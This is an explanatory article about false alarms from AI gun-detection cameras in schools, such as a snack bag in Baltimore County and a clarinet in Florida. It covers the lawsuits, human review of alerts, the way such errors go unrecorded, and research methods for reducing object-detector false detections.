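The inspector general also concluded that the software showed no bias, because it detects objects and does not consider race or gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that race played a part. His grandfather has asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which is a question about people rather than software. The inspector general's reasoning is incomplete even for the software, because a detector with no category for race could still make more false detections around darker hands, for example if they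 contrast differently with the things they hold. Ruling this out would require comparing false alarm rates between groups.

Most of the other findings concern how the alert travelled. Fifteen people received it, five in the school system and ten in the police department. Smith opened it from a text message, followed the link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image. According to the report, zooming in like this on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". Smith noticed the cancellation only after trying to reach safety staff and speaking to the police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

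District officials told investigators that principals had been trained in person before the system went live, but the inspector general could not confirm this because the officials supplied no attendance logs. The report recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators in November.

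The inspector general found that 96 per cent of flagged objects were filtered out and that fewer than 1 per cent of forwarded alerts required police, but these figures do not establish the detector's own error rate. Matthews credits the filtering to a "monitoring system", which might include software as well as staff. The second figure measures only the response an alert required. Alerts that needed no police could include correct detections, such as an officer's own pistol, as well as replicas. To work out how often the detector was plainly wrong, the district would have to sort its cancelled alerts by what the flagged object actually was.

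For the same reason, the figures do not show that the detector was right more often than the lawsuit suggests. Even if bags, phones and umbrellas had set off nearly all the cancelled alerts, the share of alerts that required police would still be below 1 per cent.

### The lawsuit and the missed gun in Nashville

On 17 November 2026, Allen and the three friends who were with him sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which helps represent them, alleges in *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) that school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts, and that Omnilert's staff, the principal and the police all missed or ignored clear evidence that there was no gun. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026)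 quotes the complaint as saying that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts".

The complaint describes a larger police operation than the school did. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the complaint as saying that at least six police cars and eight officers came, and that officers handcuffed and searched all four boys. Smith's letter to parents had said that police searched one student and that others witnessed it. The complaint also says that one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert", after the search. According to Matthews, it alleges that Smith sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original footage. If so, the officer received the suspicious picture without notice that the alert had been cancelled.

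No court has ruled on these allegations. The police department said at the time that its officers had responded "appropriately and proportionally" to the information they had.

According to the Committee's case page, *Omnilert*, the students want damages and a court order. The order would stop the county from using Omnilert or similar systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. The order would not require a more accurate detector. The software could still flag snack bags, as long as someone reliably stopped the alerts.

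Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over failing to detect a gun. In January 2025, a 17-year-old with a handgun killed a 16-year-old student, Josselin Corea Escalante, and then himself at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. The school's Omnilert software did not raise an alert before the shooting. *School shooting survivor sues AI gun detection firm failed to spot weapon* quotes a spokesperson for the Nashville schools, who said that because of where the gunman was, the imagery "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read".

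A student injured by the gunman sued Omnilert and the system's installer in May 2026. The suit alleges that Omnilert oversold the product and did not properly disclose how much it depends on camera placement, lighting and distance. SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* points out that on this claim the company could be liable even if the software worked as designed. These allegations, too, remain unproven.

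Changing the alert threshold might have achieved very little at either Kenwood, in Maryland, or Antioch, in Tennessee. At Antioch, a lower threshold would have caught the handgun if the detector had put a box on it with a low score, such as 0.05, but it would also have flagged many more bags and phones. If the gun covered too few pixels, the detector may have produced no box at all, and no threshold could have helped. The spokesperson's account fits either explanation. At Kenwood, a higher threshold would have been a poor way to prevent the false alert if its score really was 90 per cent.

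### What reviewers catch and what gets past them

Reviewers clearly catch a great deal. A formula for combining evidence shows how much a review is worth:

odds after review = odds before review × (share of guns passed / share of other objects passed)

Suppose Omnilert's monitors forward every real gun that is flagged and 4 per cent of the other flagged objects, roughly the share that the inspector general's figure implies. Their review then multiplies the odds that a forwarded object is a gun by 25. If one flagged object in 2,500 is a gun, about one forwarded object in 100 is. A second, equally accurate reviewer would raise this to about one in five.

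The second step works only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. The first reviewer has already removed the objects that are easy to tell from a gun, so the remaining false alarms have fooled both the detector and a person. If the second reviewer sees the same picture and passes everything the first passed, the ratio is one and the second review adds nothing.

Showing reviewers an enlarged crop around the detector's box can mislead them. The detector flags a bag when it looks most like a gun, and the crop removes much of the context that would correct that impression, such as a friend with a similar bag or a hand moving toward a mouth. Reviewers of another company's system let through an alert over a clarinet at a school in Florida.

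At Kenwood, the district's safety staff reached a different judgement from Omnilert's monitor, and the video may have helped them. The company says its team reviewed an image, then sent the district an image and a video. Smith also had the video, but she paused it and enlarged one frame, which gave her much the same view that had misled the monitor. Zooming in may also have hidden the cancellation from her.

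Long runs of false alerts can also make reviewers careless. In Baltimore County, someone who cancelled every forwarded alert without looking would have made the right decision about calling the police more than 99 per cent of the time. So a reviewer's record of correct decisions is almost useless for judging whether they are paying attention. Testing their attention requires mixing staged pictures of guns into the queue and counting how many they catch. Kenwood is not an example of this carelessness, since Smith took the alert more seriously than the safety staff did.

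It is a better example of unclear authority. Under the district's stated procedure, only trained staff in its safety department validate or cancel alerts, and other administrators receive them "for awareness purposes". Yet the district's spokesperson first told The Banner that Smith had followed protocol by alerting the school's officer, and later clarified that administrators should work directly with the central security staff. A principal with a picture of an apparent gun on her phone could easily make the same mistake as the spokesperson.

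Sending the alert to more people made this kind of mistake more likely. Suppose each of the 15 recipients independently has a 1 per cent chance of overlooking a cancellation and acting on the alert. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^15, or 14 per cent. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert's alerts only to its security team. Its head of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner that "principals are not security experts" and that the district had not had any false positives. He also described contacting parents when the system flags students playing with toy weapons, so he presumably does not count those alerts as false positives.

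### Phone and seatbelt cameras in Queensland

Photos from Queensland's road cameras go through more stages of review. Image-recognition software checks photos of passing vehicles for drivers holding phones and people not wearing seatbelts. Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the 2024 totals for each stage.

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
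|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the software | 208.4 million | |
| Reviews by the camera company's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Reviews by the state revenue office | 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | 83% |

The company's reviewers rejected about 95 per cent of what the software sent them, close to the 96 per cent that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out. The revenue office, where two people check each case, then rejected roughly another 23,000, or one in six of those it received. If the state had fined drivers based on the software alone, it could have issued more than 20 fines for each one it actually sent.

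A reviewer may also reject a case because the photograph is too unclear to support a fine, so not every rejected case was a false detection. The software can assess the same photograph more than once, so the top figure is not a count of vehicles. The last figure includes fines that the state later withdrew. The auditors say the large number of first-stage reviews is partly deliberate, because it lets people check more of the software's decisions while its accuracy improves.

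The company's reviewers see pictures that the system automatically crops to protect the privacy of the people in them. Cropping may remove context that would expose a look-alike, which could be one reason the revenue office still rejects so many cases, although the auditors did not test this. The transport department also checks the software's results against human assessments every week, and the revenue office's feedback goes back to the company. Even so, the auditors found that the department had not fully assessed the system's ethical risks.

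Queensland differs from Kenwood mainly in who can act. A case has to pass the company's reviewer and then the revenue office before anyone receives a fine, and the driver can still contest it in court. In Baltimore County, three officials rejected the alert, but one other recipient could still set off a police response.

A school could copy Queensland's rule and require several people to agree before anyone calls the police, but they would have minutes rather than days to decide. The rule would also make the school miss more guns. If three reviewers each recognise 98 per cent of real guns, and their mistakes are independent, all three will recognise only 94 per cent of the guns that the detector finds. Queensland would lose some fines by missing 6 per cent of phone offences, but a school would be dismissing six of every hundred real guns that its software had found.

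## Why a known mistake is not recorded as a defect

On 9 December 2025, police rushed to Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, after an alert from ZeroEyes, a company whose software scans school cameras for guns. The alert described a man in camouflage holding a suspected weapon like a shouldered rifle. The school locked down and an officer searched the classrooms. According to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), dispatchers then told the officer that a closer look at the image suggested a band instrument. The officer found a student with a clarinet in the band room, where students were hiding. The boy had dressed for a Christmas-themed dress-up day as a military character from the film *Red One*. WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet...* adds that his costume included a tactical vest.

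ZeroEyes says trained employees review every alert before it goes out, so at least one person had probably looked at the clarinet and passed it on. Co-founder Sam Alaimo told The Washington Post, "We don't think we made an ...", and argued that it was better to send police than not to. The district's superintendent told a parent that the safety system had worked as intended, and Omnilert said roughly the same about Kenwood.

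Alaimo's statement is reasonable as a claim about the decision to call the police. People who see what looks like a rifle in a school have to act on the picture, and they can be right to do so even if the object is a clarinet. But a detector that labels a clarinet as a gun has still made a false detection.

Two outside catalogues did record a failure, but neither based its label on an examination of the software. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1312*, an automatic classifier filed the case under "lack of capability or robustness". An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School* (2025) describes the case as a malfunction and the lockdown as automatic, omitting the human reviewers.

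Alaimo also said that school and police officials want an alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt". If that is the requirement, a false alarm almost never violates it, and only a missed gun is clearly an error.

### Software bugs and error rates

An ordinary software bug makes a program behave differently from how it was supposed to, and a programmer can usually find and correct the faulty instructions. In March 2025, Honda recalled 3,092 Accords in Japan because a warning sound failed if the driver used the parking system with a password screen still open. The recall notice from the transport ministry, MLIT (2025), attributes the failure to the control program and states that the cars did not comply with safety standards. Even a bug that endangers nobody directly can get a detailed public record. Hong Kong Transport Department's *Recall Detail* describes a Honda dashboard that could reset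 the odometer to zero if the driver started the car with a low battery. It gives the cause, the consequence, the remedy, a launch date of 3 March 2026 and a tentative completion date ten years later.

The requirement for a detector is usually an error rate. *Developing AI Products Part 3*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the conditions in which an AI product has to work and the performance it must reach in them as two of the most important parts of its specification. A requirement of 95 per cent precision allows any five boxes in every hundred to be wrong, and a clarinet labelled as a gun can be one of them. There is also no single line of code to correct, because the clarinet's score comes from many learned weights that also help to produce the scores of real guns.

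Detectors can also have ordinary bugs, and the two kinds of fault may look the same from the outside. An engineer interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) recalled a bug that would have been "impossible to discover" once the model was in use, because it would only have lowered accuracy slightly. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), a later account of the same interviews, explains that someone had swapped two variables in code that added altered copies of the training examples, and a colleague happened to notice the mistake in a code review.

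The 2022 account also quotes an engineer who considered poor performance on one group of inputs less a matter of debugging than of collecting more data, since "maybe it's not a bug" and the model may have seen too few examples. That may well be true of clarinets, but swapped variables can produce the same false detection as missing examples. A developer who treats the detection as normal error without investigating may therefore overlook a bug that a programmer could fix in minutes.

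### What the road-vehicle standards cover

Carmakers have separate standards for systems that break and systems that work as built but not well enough. ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of a car's electrical and electronic systems, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, including failed components and programs that do not meet their requirements. MLIT's *改善箇所説明図* ("Explanatory Diagram of the Improvement") describes such a malfunction in Honda SENSING, Honda's driver-assistance package. The start-up program could leave the front camera off, so that automatic emergency braking did not work although its indicator light showed it as on. The remedy was to rewrite the program in every affected car.

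ISO 21448 (2022), the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise even though nothing has malfunctioned, such as when a camera mistakes a billboard for a road sign. Engineers who follow it look for conditions that trigger such errors, estimate the harm, reduce the risk if it is unreasonable, and keep looking for new triggers after the cars are on the road. They sort situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. A driver's report can make an unknown look-alike known, but whether it is hazardous depends on what the car does next. A false icon on the dashboard is a nuisance, while braking hard for a sign that does not exist could cause a crash.

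ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends both approaches to AI components in road vehicles. It covers inadequate outputs from trained models as well as design errors and hardware faults. It also sets out how developers should specify a model's performance, manage its training and test data, argue that it is safe enough, and monitor it in use. Addressing gaps in the training data is therefore part of the safety work, and such gaps do not excuse a model's mistakes.

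A carmaker can thus say truthfully that a detector has not malfunctioned and still have a safety problem to deal with. The three documents do not apply to school cameras, but the same reasoning does. Saying that a detector "worked as intended" addresses whether it malfunctioned, which is the concern of ISO 26262, but not whether its intended function is safe, which is the concern of ISO 21448.

### Mistakes within the accepted rate

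A look-alike may be left off the list of defects because the system still meets its limit on false alarms. Suppose a school district has 100 cameras and accepts 0.3 false alarms per camera per day, the limit that IPVM attributed to a security manager. That allows 30 a day. If the system normally raises 25, and a sign that looks like a gun in the afternoon sun adds one more each day, the total is 26. The system passes, even though anyone who watched that camera for a week could predict the next false alarm almost to the minute.

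This explanation only works if someone set a rate, and there is little public evidence that anyone did in the school cases. Omnilert's figures became public because an inspector general investigated complaints. ZeroEyes told The Washington Post that its product had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but the article doesn't give the number of false alarms. About half of the company's alerts were right if it sent out 1,000 false ones, but only about one in a hundred if it sent out 99,000. The newspaper mentions one other false alert by ZeroEyes, over a supposed rifle in Clute, Texas, in 2023, but two known cases are too few to estimate the rate.

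### Mistakes that reviewers absorb

Most false detections never become incidents because someone dismisses them first, as reviewers did in Queensland and Baltimore County. If a sign in the afternoon sun sets off a false alarm every day and a reviewer takes ten seconds to dismiss it, that adds up to about an hour a year, which is too little for any manager to pay to retrain the detector.

A person who dismisses an alert has identified a look-alike, which could still be added to a list. Whether it is added depends on how the organisation passes on information. *Zeno* (2023), which presents a tool for evaluating machine learning models, includes interviews with 18 practitioners. In 12 of their teams, customer service staff went through users' complaints and passed them to the engineers. One team also set up an internal website where anyone could enter an input and the output they expected, and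 the team tested new models on these examples. A gun detection company could collect images of clarinets and snack bags in the same way and test new models on them.

Privacy and security requirements sometimes make it impossible to keep records that link each prediction to the input behind it, according to *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), a study of how teams turn machine learning prototypes into working systems. These requirements are likely to be a serious obstacle to keeping such records when the footage shows children. The study also found that poor communication between developers and the people running a system can make monitoring less effective.

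Many mistakes go unrecorded because reviewers screen them out, but that does not explain the clarinet case. ZeroEyes's staff let that alert through, and within days the police, the parents and the national press knew about it. The company was also aware of the case but denied that there had been an error.

### Costs that fall on someone else

In Florida, the students who hid and the boy whom the officer questioned bore the immediate burden of the false alarm. The boy told police he did not know that the way he held his clarinet would set off an alert. Principal Melissa Laudani then wrote to families, asking them to talk to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon". She did not mention the boy's costume or ZeroEyes's human reviewers, and the only change she asked for was in how students behave.

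Alaimo's list of people who want an alert at a fraction of a doubt consists of superintendents, school police officers, police chiefs and security directors. It does not include students or parents. Buyers who count only their own share of the harm from false alerts will choose a lower alert threshold than if they counted all of it. With the figures assumed earlier for Kenwood, the threshold for calling the police was about 1 per cent. If the district feels only a tenth of the harm of a needless armed stop, the threshold falls to about 0.1 per cent.

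By contrast, after its camera's mistake embarrassed the club and the league, Pixellot promised an improvement by the next game. This fits the explanation, although the mistake was also very public and may have been easy to fix.

However, buyers do not entirely escape the consequences, as the lawsuit against Baltimore County shows. Some of the people affected may also accept the trade-off. Kylee Ciullo, a parent who contacted WKMG News 6, thought that ZeroEyes had done its job. She complained that the district had not told families about the costume, so people were joking about the system instead of taking the alert seriously.

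### Honda and the ramen shop logo

The logo of Tenkaippin, a Japanese ramen chain, is a red disc with a white brushstroke across it, and it looks very much like a no-entry sign. SoraNews24 (2018) collected posts by drivers whose Hondas had apparently confused the two. One driver was sitting in a Tenkaippin car park in September 2018 when the no-entry symbol appeared on the dashboard, and another had posted a similar picture in December 2017. These reports are anecdotal, and the article contains no comment from Honda, but the resemblance makes them easy to believe.

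Here the mistake harms the car's owner, so the previous explanation does not apply. The harm is also tiny, because the driver sees a symbol, looks up and sees a restaurant.

In its Japanese owner's manual, Honda explains that the camera recognises four kinds of sign, including no entry, and shows them on the dashboard. Honda warns that the system may display a sign that does not exist if something nearby, such as a signboard or banner, resembles one in colour, shape or design. *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations*, from an American Honda manual, has the same warning about "things that look similar in color or shape to recognized objects", as does the HR-V manual (Honda, 2022). The Japanese manual refers the driver to a separate dashboard message if the recognition system breaks down, but a look-alike gets no such message because Honda lists it among the system's limits.

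Writing a warning certainly takes less work than repairing the detector. One sentence covers the ramen logo and every other look-alike in the country, whereas a repair would require Honda to collect pictures, retrain the detector, check that it still found faded and half-hidden no-entry signs, and install the new version in cars. Warnings also make the driver responsible for catching the error. Honda's *About Traffic Sign Recognition System*, for British drivers, advises "Do not rely too much on the system", and Mazda's *Warnings and Cautions for Using the Traffic Sign Recognition System (TSR)* tells drivers to check the signs themselves.

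None of this proves that Honda weighed the two costs and chose the warning. The warning is worded generally, so Honda may not have known about Tenkaippin when it wrote it. The posts date from 2017 and 2018, so current Hondas may behave differently outside the restaurant. Honda's response to the camera's start-up fault does show that it can change the software in cars it has already sold.

A warning also protects only people who can act on it. A Honda driver can compare the symbol with the street, but the boy in Oviedo could not see the alert about him.

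### When false alarms are worth tolerating

Honda may have been right not to correct the detector's mistake about the logo. Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) promotes sign recognition partly because a warning about a no-entry sign can help prevent wrong-way driving (*交通標識認識システムの普及促進*, "Promoting Traffic Sign Recognition Systems"). Retraining the detector to ignore the logo would do more harm than the mistake does if it made the detector miss even a few real signs on motorway slip roads.

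ZeroEyes's position is also defensible. Its reviewers saw a person in camouflage apparently aiming a rifle at a door. If they had dismissed a real gunman, people might have died, whereas the lockdown caused no physical injuries as far as the reports show. But dispatchers recognised a possible instrument once they looked more closely, so briefly delaying the lockdown for a second look might have prevented it.

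Critics doubt that human review keeps false alarms to a reasonable number. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Washington Post that reviewers who hear that seconds may be critical will "err on the side of saying it's a weapon". Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network, which trains schools in crisis prevention, warned of alarm fatigue and of the danger of armed police entering a school to look for a shooter.

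These arguments all concern how many false alarms to accept, and none is a reason to leave an accepted one unrecorded. Recording a look-alike takes very little effort, even when changing the detector to reject it would be a mistake. Without a record, the detector's owner cannot tell whether the false alarms are still worth accepting.

Someone who had made the trade-off deliberately could show the figures behind it. For a school system, these would include false alarm rates and recall from a trial on its own cameras, before and after human review. Publishing them would let parents, not only the officials who made the trade-off, judge it.

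A log of look-alikes would show repeated mistakes that are not visible in the overall rate. In the district with 100 cameras, a typical camera raises seven or eight false alarms in 30 days, while the one facing the sign raises about 38. If false alarms occurred at random, the chance of a given camera raising even 30 would be less than one in ten million. The total of 26 a day looks normal, but anyone who sorted the log by camera would notice the one facing the sign. To protect privacy, the picture of the child could be deleted and a description of the object kept.

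A named person should also own the decision to tolerate a look-alike, and the decision should expire on a set date unless that person renews it. Hong Kong's odometer recall similarly has a date by which the authorities expect the work to end. A new version of the detector, or an alert that reaches the police, would be a reason to review the decision sooner.

ZeroEyes may keep such records privately. But a company that does not consider the clarinet alert an error could leave it out of even a careful list of errors. The log should therefore record what each flagged object turned out to be, whether or not anyone thinks the alert was a mistake.

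## Repairs and their limits

A log of what each flagged object turned out to be also gives developers examples for retraining. Developers have long retrained detectors on hard negatives, which are non-target examples that the detector gets wrong. *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016) traces this method, called hard-negative mining, back to Sung and Poggio.

Developers have to select negatives because there are far too many to use. *Learning detectors quickly using structured covariance matrices* (2014) explains that every part of every picture without the target could serve as one. Developers train a first detector on a random sample of negatives. They run it on images that contain no targets, where every box is a false detection, and add the highest-scoring boxes to the training set as background. Then they train again and search with the new detector, which makes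 different mistakes.

According to *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016), most successful detectors had used some form of this loop. The paper's own version selects hard examples during training, which is faster but can only find look-alikes in images the developers already have. When Lygouras and colleagues' swimmer detector mistook boats for swimmers, they went further and collected new pictures of the objects it had got wrong.

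Collecting mistakes by hand takes more work as detectors improve, because someone has to search more footage to find each one. *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection* (2018) automates the search by looking for detections that appear in one frame but not in the frames before and after. Many of these detections are false, and retraining on them often improved the detector. But a detector can mistake a buoy or a road sign for its target for hundreds of frames in a row, and this method would miss that mistake.

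Automatic mining can also collect real targets that annotators overlooked, like the unboxed doughnuts in COCO. If developers added these to the training set as background, they would train the detector to ignore doughnuts. Someone therefore has to check the mined examples before the detector trains on them.

The alternative is to give the look-alike its own class, as in the buoy example. This takes more work, and neither the sea-rescue competition nor the drone researchers clearly measured how much it helps.

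### Training on things that resemble the target

Developers can also train a detector to reject things that resemble its targets, without waiting for a particular mistake. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) first checked the test images that researchers normally use for unknown objects, then tested this approach on three kinds of detector.

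One standard test set has 1,852 images from OpenImages, none of which should contain an object that the detector was trained to detect. The researchers checked the images with another detector, which had more than 500 classes, and found 220 such objects in 104 of them. These made up 12.75 per cent of the objects reported by detectors trained on PASCAL VOC, and 13.77 per cent of those reported by detectors trained on BDD100k's driving scenes. The test counted each of these detections as an error, even when the detector had correctly reported a car.

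Such images make filters for unknown objects look worse than they are. The usual measure, FPR95, is the share of unknown objects that a filter accepts when its threshold keeps 95 per cent of the known ones. The mislabelled images had raised it by 9.85 percentage points for PASCAL VOC and 5.58 for driving scenes. The researchers also found the opposite fault, unknown objects in about 17 per cent of the driving test images and 9 per cent of the VOC ones. All these counts are estimates, because they rely on another detector, which can also make mistakes.

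Wu and colleagues then built two cleaner test sets of 1,000 images each, one with objects that resemble the known classes and one with objects that do not. For retraining, they took about 2,000 images from Caltech 256, an older collection of photographs. They call this set "synthesized", but it consists of ordinary photographs, in categories that a language model had suggested as close to the known classes. They continued training each detector on its original images plus these photographs, in which everything counted as background:

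loss = loss on original images + λ × loss on near-target images

The table shows the total number of false detections on the two new test sets. The filter compares the features of each box with those of its nearest neighbours among known objects.

| Detector and original training data | Original | Filter only | Retraining only | Both | Reduction with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, driving scenes | 1,367 | 734 | 218 | 127 | 91% |
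| Faster R-CNN, driving scenes | 4,210 | 2,115 | 636 | 374 | 91% |
| RT-DETR, driving scenes | 4,365 | 2,660 | 1,393 | 765 | 82% |
| YOLOv10, VOC | 1,386 | 617 | 457 | 194 | 86% |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 3,485 | 1,833 | 1,797 | 963 | 72% |
| RT-DETR, VOC | 3,900 | 2,644 | 1,930 | 856 | 78% |

The paper's headline figure of 91 per cent comes from using both retraining and the filter. Retraining alone removed 84 per cent of YOLOv10's false detections in the driving case, but only 48 per cent of Faster R-CNN's in the VOC case.

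The researchers report that retraining YOLOv10 lowered its mAP by about one point. They found no clear loss on small objects, but the original driving detector scored only 2.8 out of 100 on these, so its score could not have fallen far.

Faster R-CNN normally ignores its own background score, so the researchers added a rule that discards a box if "background" scores higher than every object class. On driving scenes, the rule raised precision from 61 to 76 per cent but lowered recall from 72 to 64 per cent. The detector therefore missed about one in ten of the objects it had previously found, some of them small or partly hidden, although its mAP fell by only 1.2 points. Using the filter as well makes the detector miss more objects, because the filter's threshold is set to reject 5 per cent of the detections on known images.

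The choice of near-target photographs also involves a trade-off between reducing false detections and preserving mAP. In a separate test, the researchers selected categories by how close their names were in meaning to the driving classes. The closest categories reduced YOLOv10's false detections from 1,344 to 203 but lowered its mAP from 26.3 to 24.6. The most distant categories reduced false detections only to 334 but lowered mAP only to 25.2.

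The same method can correct a known mistake with few examples. Detectors trained on driving scenes often reported horses as pedestrians. Retraining on 100 photographs of horses reduced these errors from more than 1,000 to about 300 on some 900 other horse photographs. In a further test, retraining on 64 photographs removed more than 60 per cent of the false detections and retraining on 200 removed more than 80 per cent, but using more than 200 added little. A company that knows its detector mistakes clarinets for guns might therefore remove most of these errors with only a few hundred pictures of clarinets. It might need more because people hold clarinets in many ways and the school's camera may show them from far away.

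### Filters for unfamiliar objects

A filter is meant to reject boxes a detector has already produced if their contents are unlike the known classes. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, blames overconfidence partly on training that reduces errors only on familiar data. An early filter, *VOS* (2022), was designed to correct this without any pictures of unknown objects.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes how VOS works. During training, VOS treats each known class as a cloud of points, each listing one object's features. It invents new points in the sparse outer parts of each cloud and trains an extra branch of the network to separate them from real objects. When the detector runs, this branch gives every box an uncertainty score. *SAFE* (2022) leaves the detector unchanged. It trains a small separate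 network to label each box as known or unknown, using features from layers that react strongly to unfamiliar inputs.

In November 2026, Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, presented a filter called PLUM that needs no extra training. It begins with the assumption that a box contains a known object, and rejects the box if its features would be very unusual for one. PLUM averages the features inside the box and measures their distance from the nearest known class. It then compares the result only with known objects in boxes of similar size that also touch, or do not touch, the edge of the image. If S is the new box's score, where a higher score means a closer fit, and there are n reference boxes:

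rank = (1 + number of reference boxes scoring S or lower) / (n + 1)

If 9 of 999 reference boxes score no higher than the new box, its rank is 10/1,000, or 0.01. A filter that rejects ranks of 0.05 or lower would discard it. In one example, the detector called a giraffe a horse with a confidence score of 0.96. The giraffe's rank was 0.002, while a real horse's was 0.92.

Comparing each box with similar boxes matters most for small objects and objects cut off by the edge of the picture, because their features look odd even when the objects are familiar. When Lee and colleagues compared every box with all the others, a filter meant to reject 5 per cent of known objects rejected up to 36.6 per cent in some groups. With PLUM, which compares similar boxes, the highest figure was 7.5 per cent. A sea-rescue service would need this correction, since many of the swimmers it looks for appear tiny in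 its images.

Lee and colleagues also prove that, within each group, the filter rejects no more than the chosen share of known objects. The proof assumes that the new boxes are statistically interchangeable with the reference boxes, which may not hold on a new camera. The proof does not limit how many unknown objects the filter accepts. When the detector labeled a zebra as a horse, PLUM accepted the box because the zebra looked too much like a horse.

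Discarding an unfamiliar object is not always safe, because a car has to avoid fallen cargo even if its detector cannot classify it. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the boxes around unfamiliar objects and label them "unknown". They add a small module to an existing detector and train the module on part of a 504-image collection in which people boxed unknown objects. The module labels a box "unknown" if it probably contains an object but has a low score for every known class. The module does not change the label on a confident mistake, so it would not help with a cow reported at 0.96.

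### Asking a second model

A larger model can also check the detector's answer. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that outlines every object matching a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus". Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt (2026) use it to check another detector's boxes in *SAM3-O2D2*. If the detector reports a cow, their program uses SAM 3 to look for cows in the same picture. It keeps the box only if SAM 3 finds a cow with a high enough score and an overlap of at least 0.2. When a detector labelled an elephant as a cow, SAM 3 found no cow, so the program rejected the box.

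The table gives the percentage of unknown objects that each filter accepted when it kept 95 per cent of the known ones.

| Filter | VOC classes, COCO images | VOC classes, OpenImages | Driving classes, COCO images | Driving classes, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 46.35 | 54.44 | 45.88 | 37.00 |
| SAFE | 51.07 | 24.04 | 23.85 | 13.95 |
| PLUM | 44.16 | 29.25 | 24.35 | 13.87 |
| SAM3-O2D2 | 6.56 | 16.52 | 4.55 | 5.00 |

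The last row is not strictly comparable, because it comes from a different detector and a smaller selection of images, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. SAM 3 was trained on millions of phrases, so it has probably seen many of the objects that are unknown to the detector. Its weaker result on OpenImages may partly reflect the labelling faults that Wu and colleagues found. In one case, the test counted a bottle as an error although the picture showed one.

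Görnhardt and colleagues examined the 5 per cent of known objects rejected in the first test and found that 4.73 of the 5 percentage points were mistakes by the detector, such as a wrong class or a box on nothing. Only 0.27 points were real objects that SAM 3 had failed to confirm, which are the rejections that would harm a system looking for swimmers or guns.

The check works less well on small objects. It accepted 21.7 per cent of small unknown objects but 3.7 per cent of large ones, so it may be of limited use for distant drones. It also did worse when known and unknown objects appeared in the same picture, as they usually do outside a laboratory, accepting 16.2 per cent of the unknown ones.

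Both models misidentify some objects. A detector reported a pineapple as a potted plant, and SAM 3 made the same mistake. A second model that makes the same mistakes as the first adds as little as a second reviewer who sees the same misleading picture. The bag at Kenwood High School had already fooled a person, so SAM 3 might well have misidentified it too, but none of these tests involved guns.

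### When the named object is absent

Giving a model its target as a phrase can introduce a new mistake, marking something when the named object is absent. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) measured this on seven tasks that go beyond ordinary object categories. Grounded SAM 2, which combines a word-prompted detector with an earlier version of SAM, correctly marked nothing in only 38.4 per cent of cases where the named thing was absent.

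SAM 3 deals with this by computing a separate presence score, its estimate of whether the named object is anywhere in the picture:

final score = presence score × score that this candidate matches, assuming the object is present

If an image has a presence score of 0.05 for "gun", a bag that scores 0.90 as the best match gets a final score of only 0.045, the product of the two. Carion and colleagues separated the two scores because the whole scene helps in deciding whether an object is present, while placing a box depends on local detail.

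SAM 3's developers also trained it on hard negatives in the form of phrases. Another AI model proposed names of things that were absent from a picture but that SAM 3 was likely to detect by mistake. This method does not require anyone to collect pictures of each look-alike.

To test both ideas, the researchers counted only predictions scoring above 0.5, as a user with a fixed threshold would. The presence measure in the table runs from −1 to 1 and shows how well the model judges whether the object is there. The location measure shows how well it finds objects that are there. The combined score is the product of the two, with a maximum of 100.

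| Version of SAM 3 | Combined score | Presence measure | Location measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without presence score | 50.7 | 0.77 | 65.4 |
| With presence score | 52.2 | 0.82 | 63.4 |
| No hard negatives | 28.3 | 0.44 | 62.4 |
| 5 hard negatives per image | 39.4 | 0.62 | 62.9 |
| 15 per image | 41.8 | 0.67 | 62.4 |
| 30 per image | 43.0 | 0.68 | 62.8 |

The first two rows come from different training runs than the other four, so scores can be compared only within each group. The presence score, a design change, added 1.5 points but made the model slightly worse at locating objects. Training on hard negatives had a much larger effect, adding 14.7 points, almost entirely by improving the model's judgement of whether the object was present.

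The presence score can also make the model too cautious. On the seven unusual tasks, SAM 3 correctly found nothing in 99.6 per cent of cases where the target was absent, but gave an answer in only 35.9 per cent of cases where the target was present. Fixing the presence score at one changed these figures to 22.4 and 90.5 per cent. Further training on the tasks did much better than either setting, with 86.7 and 98.2 per cent.

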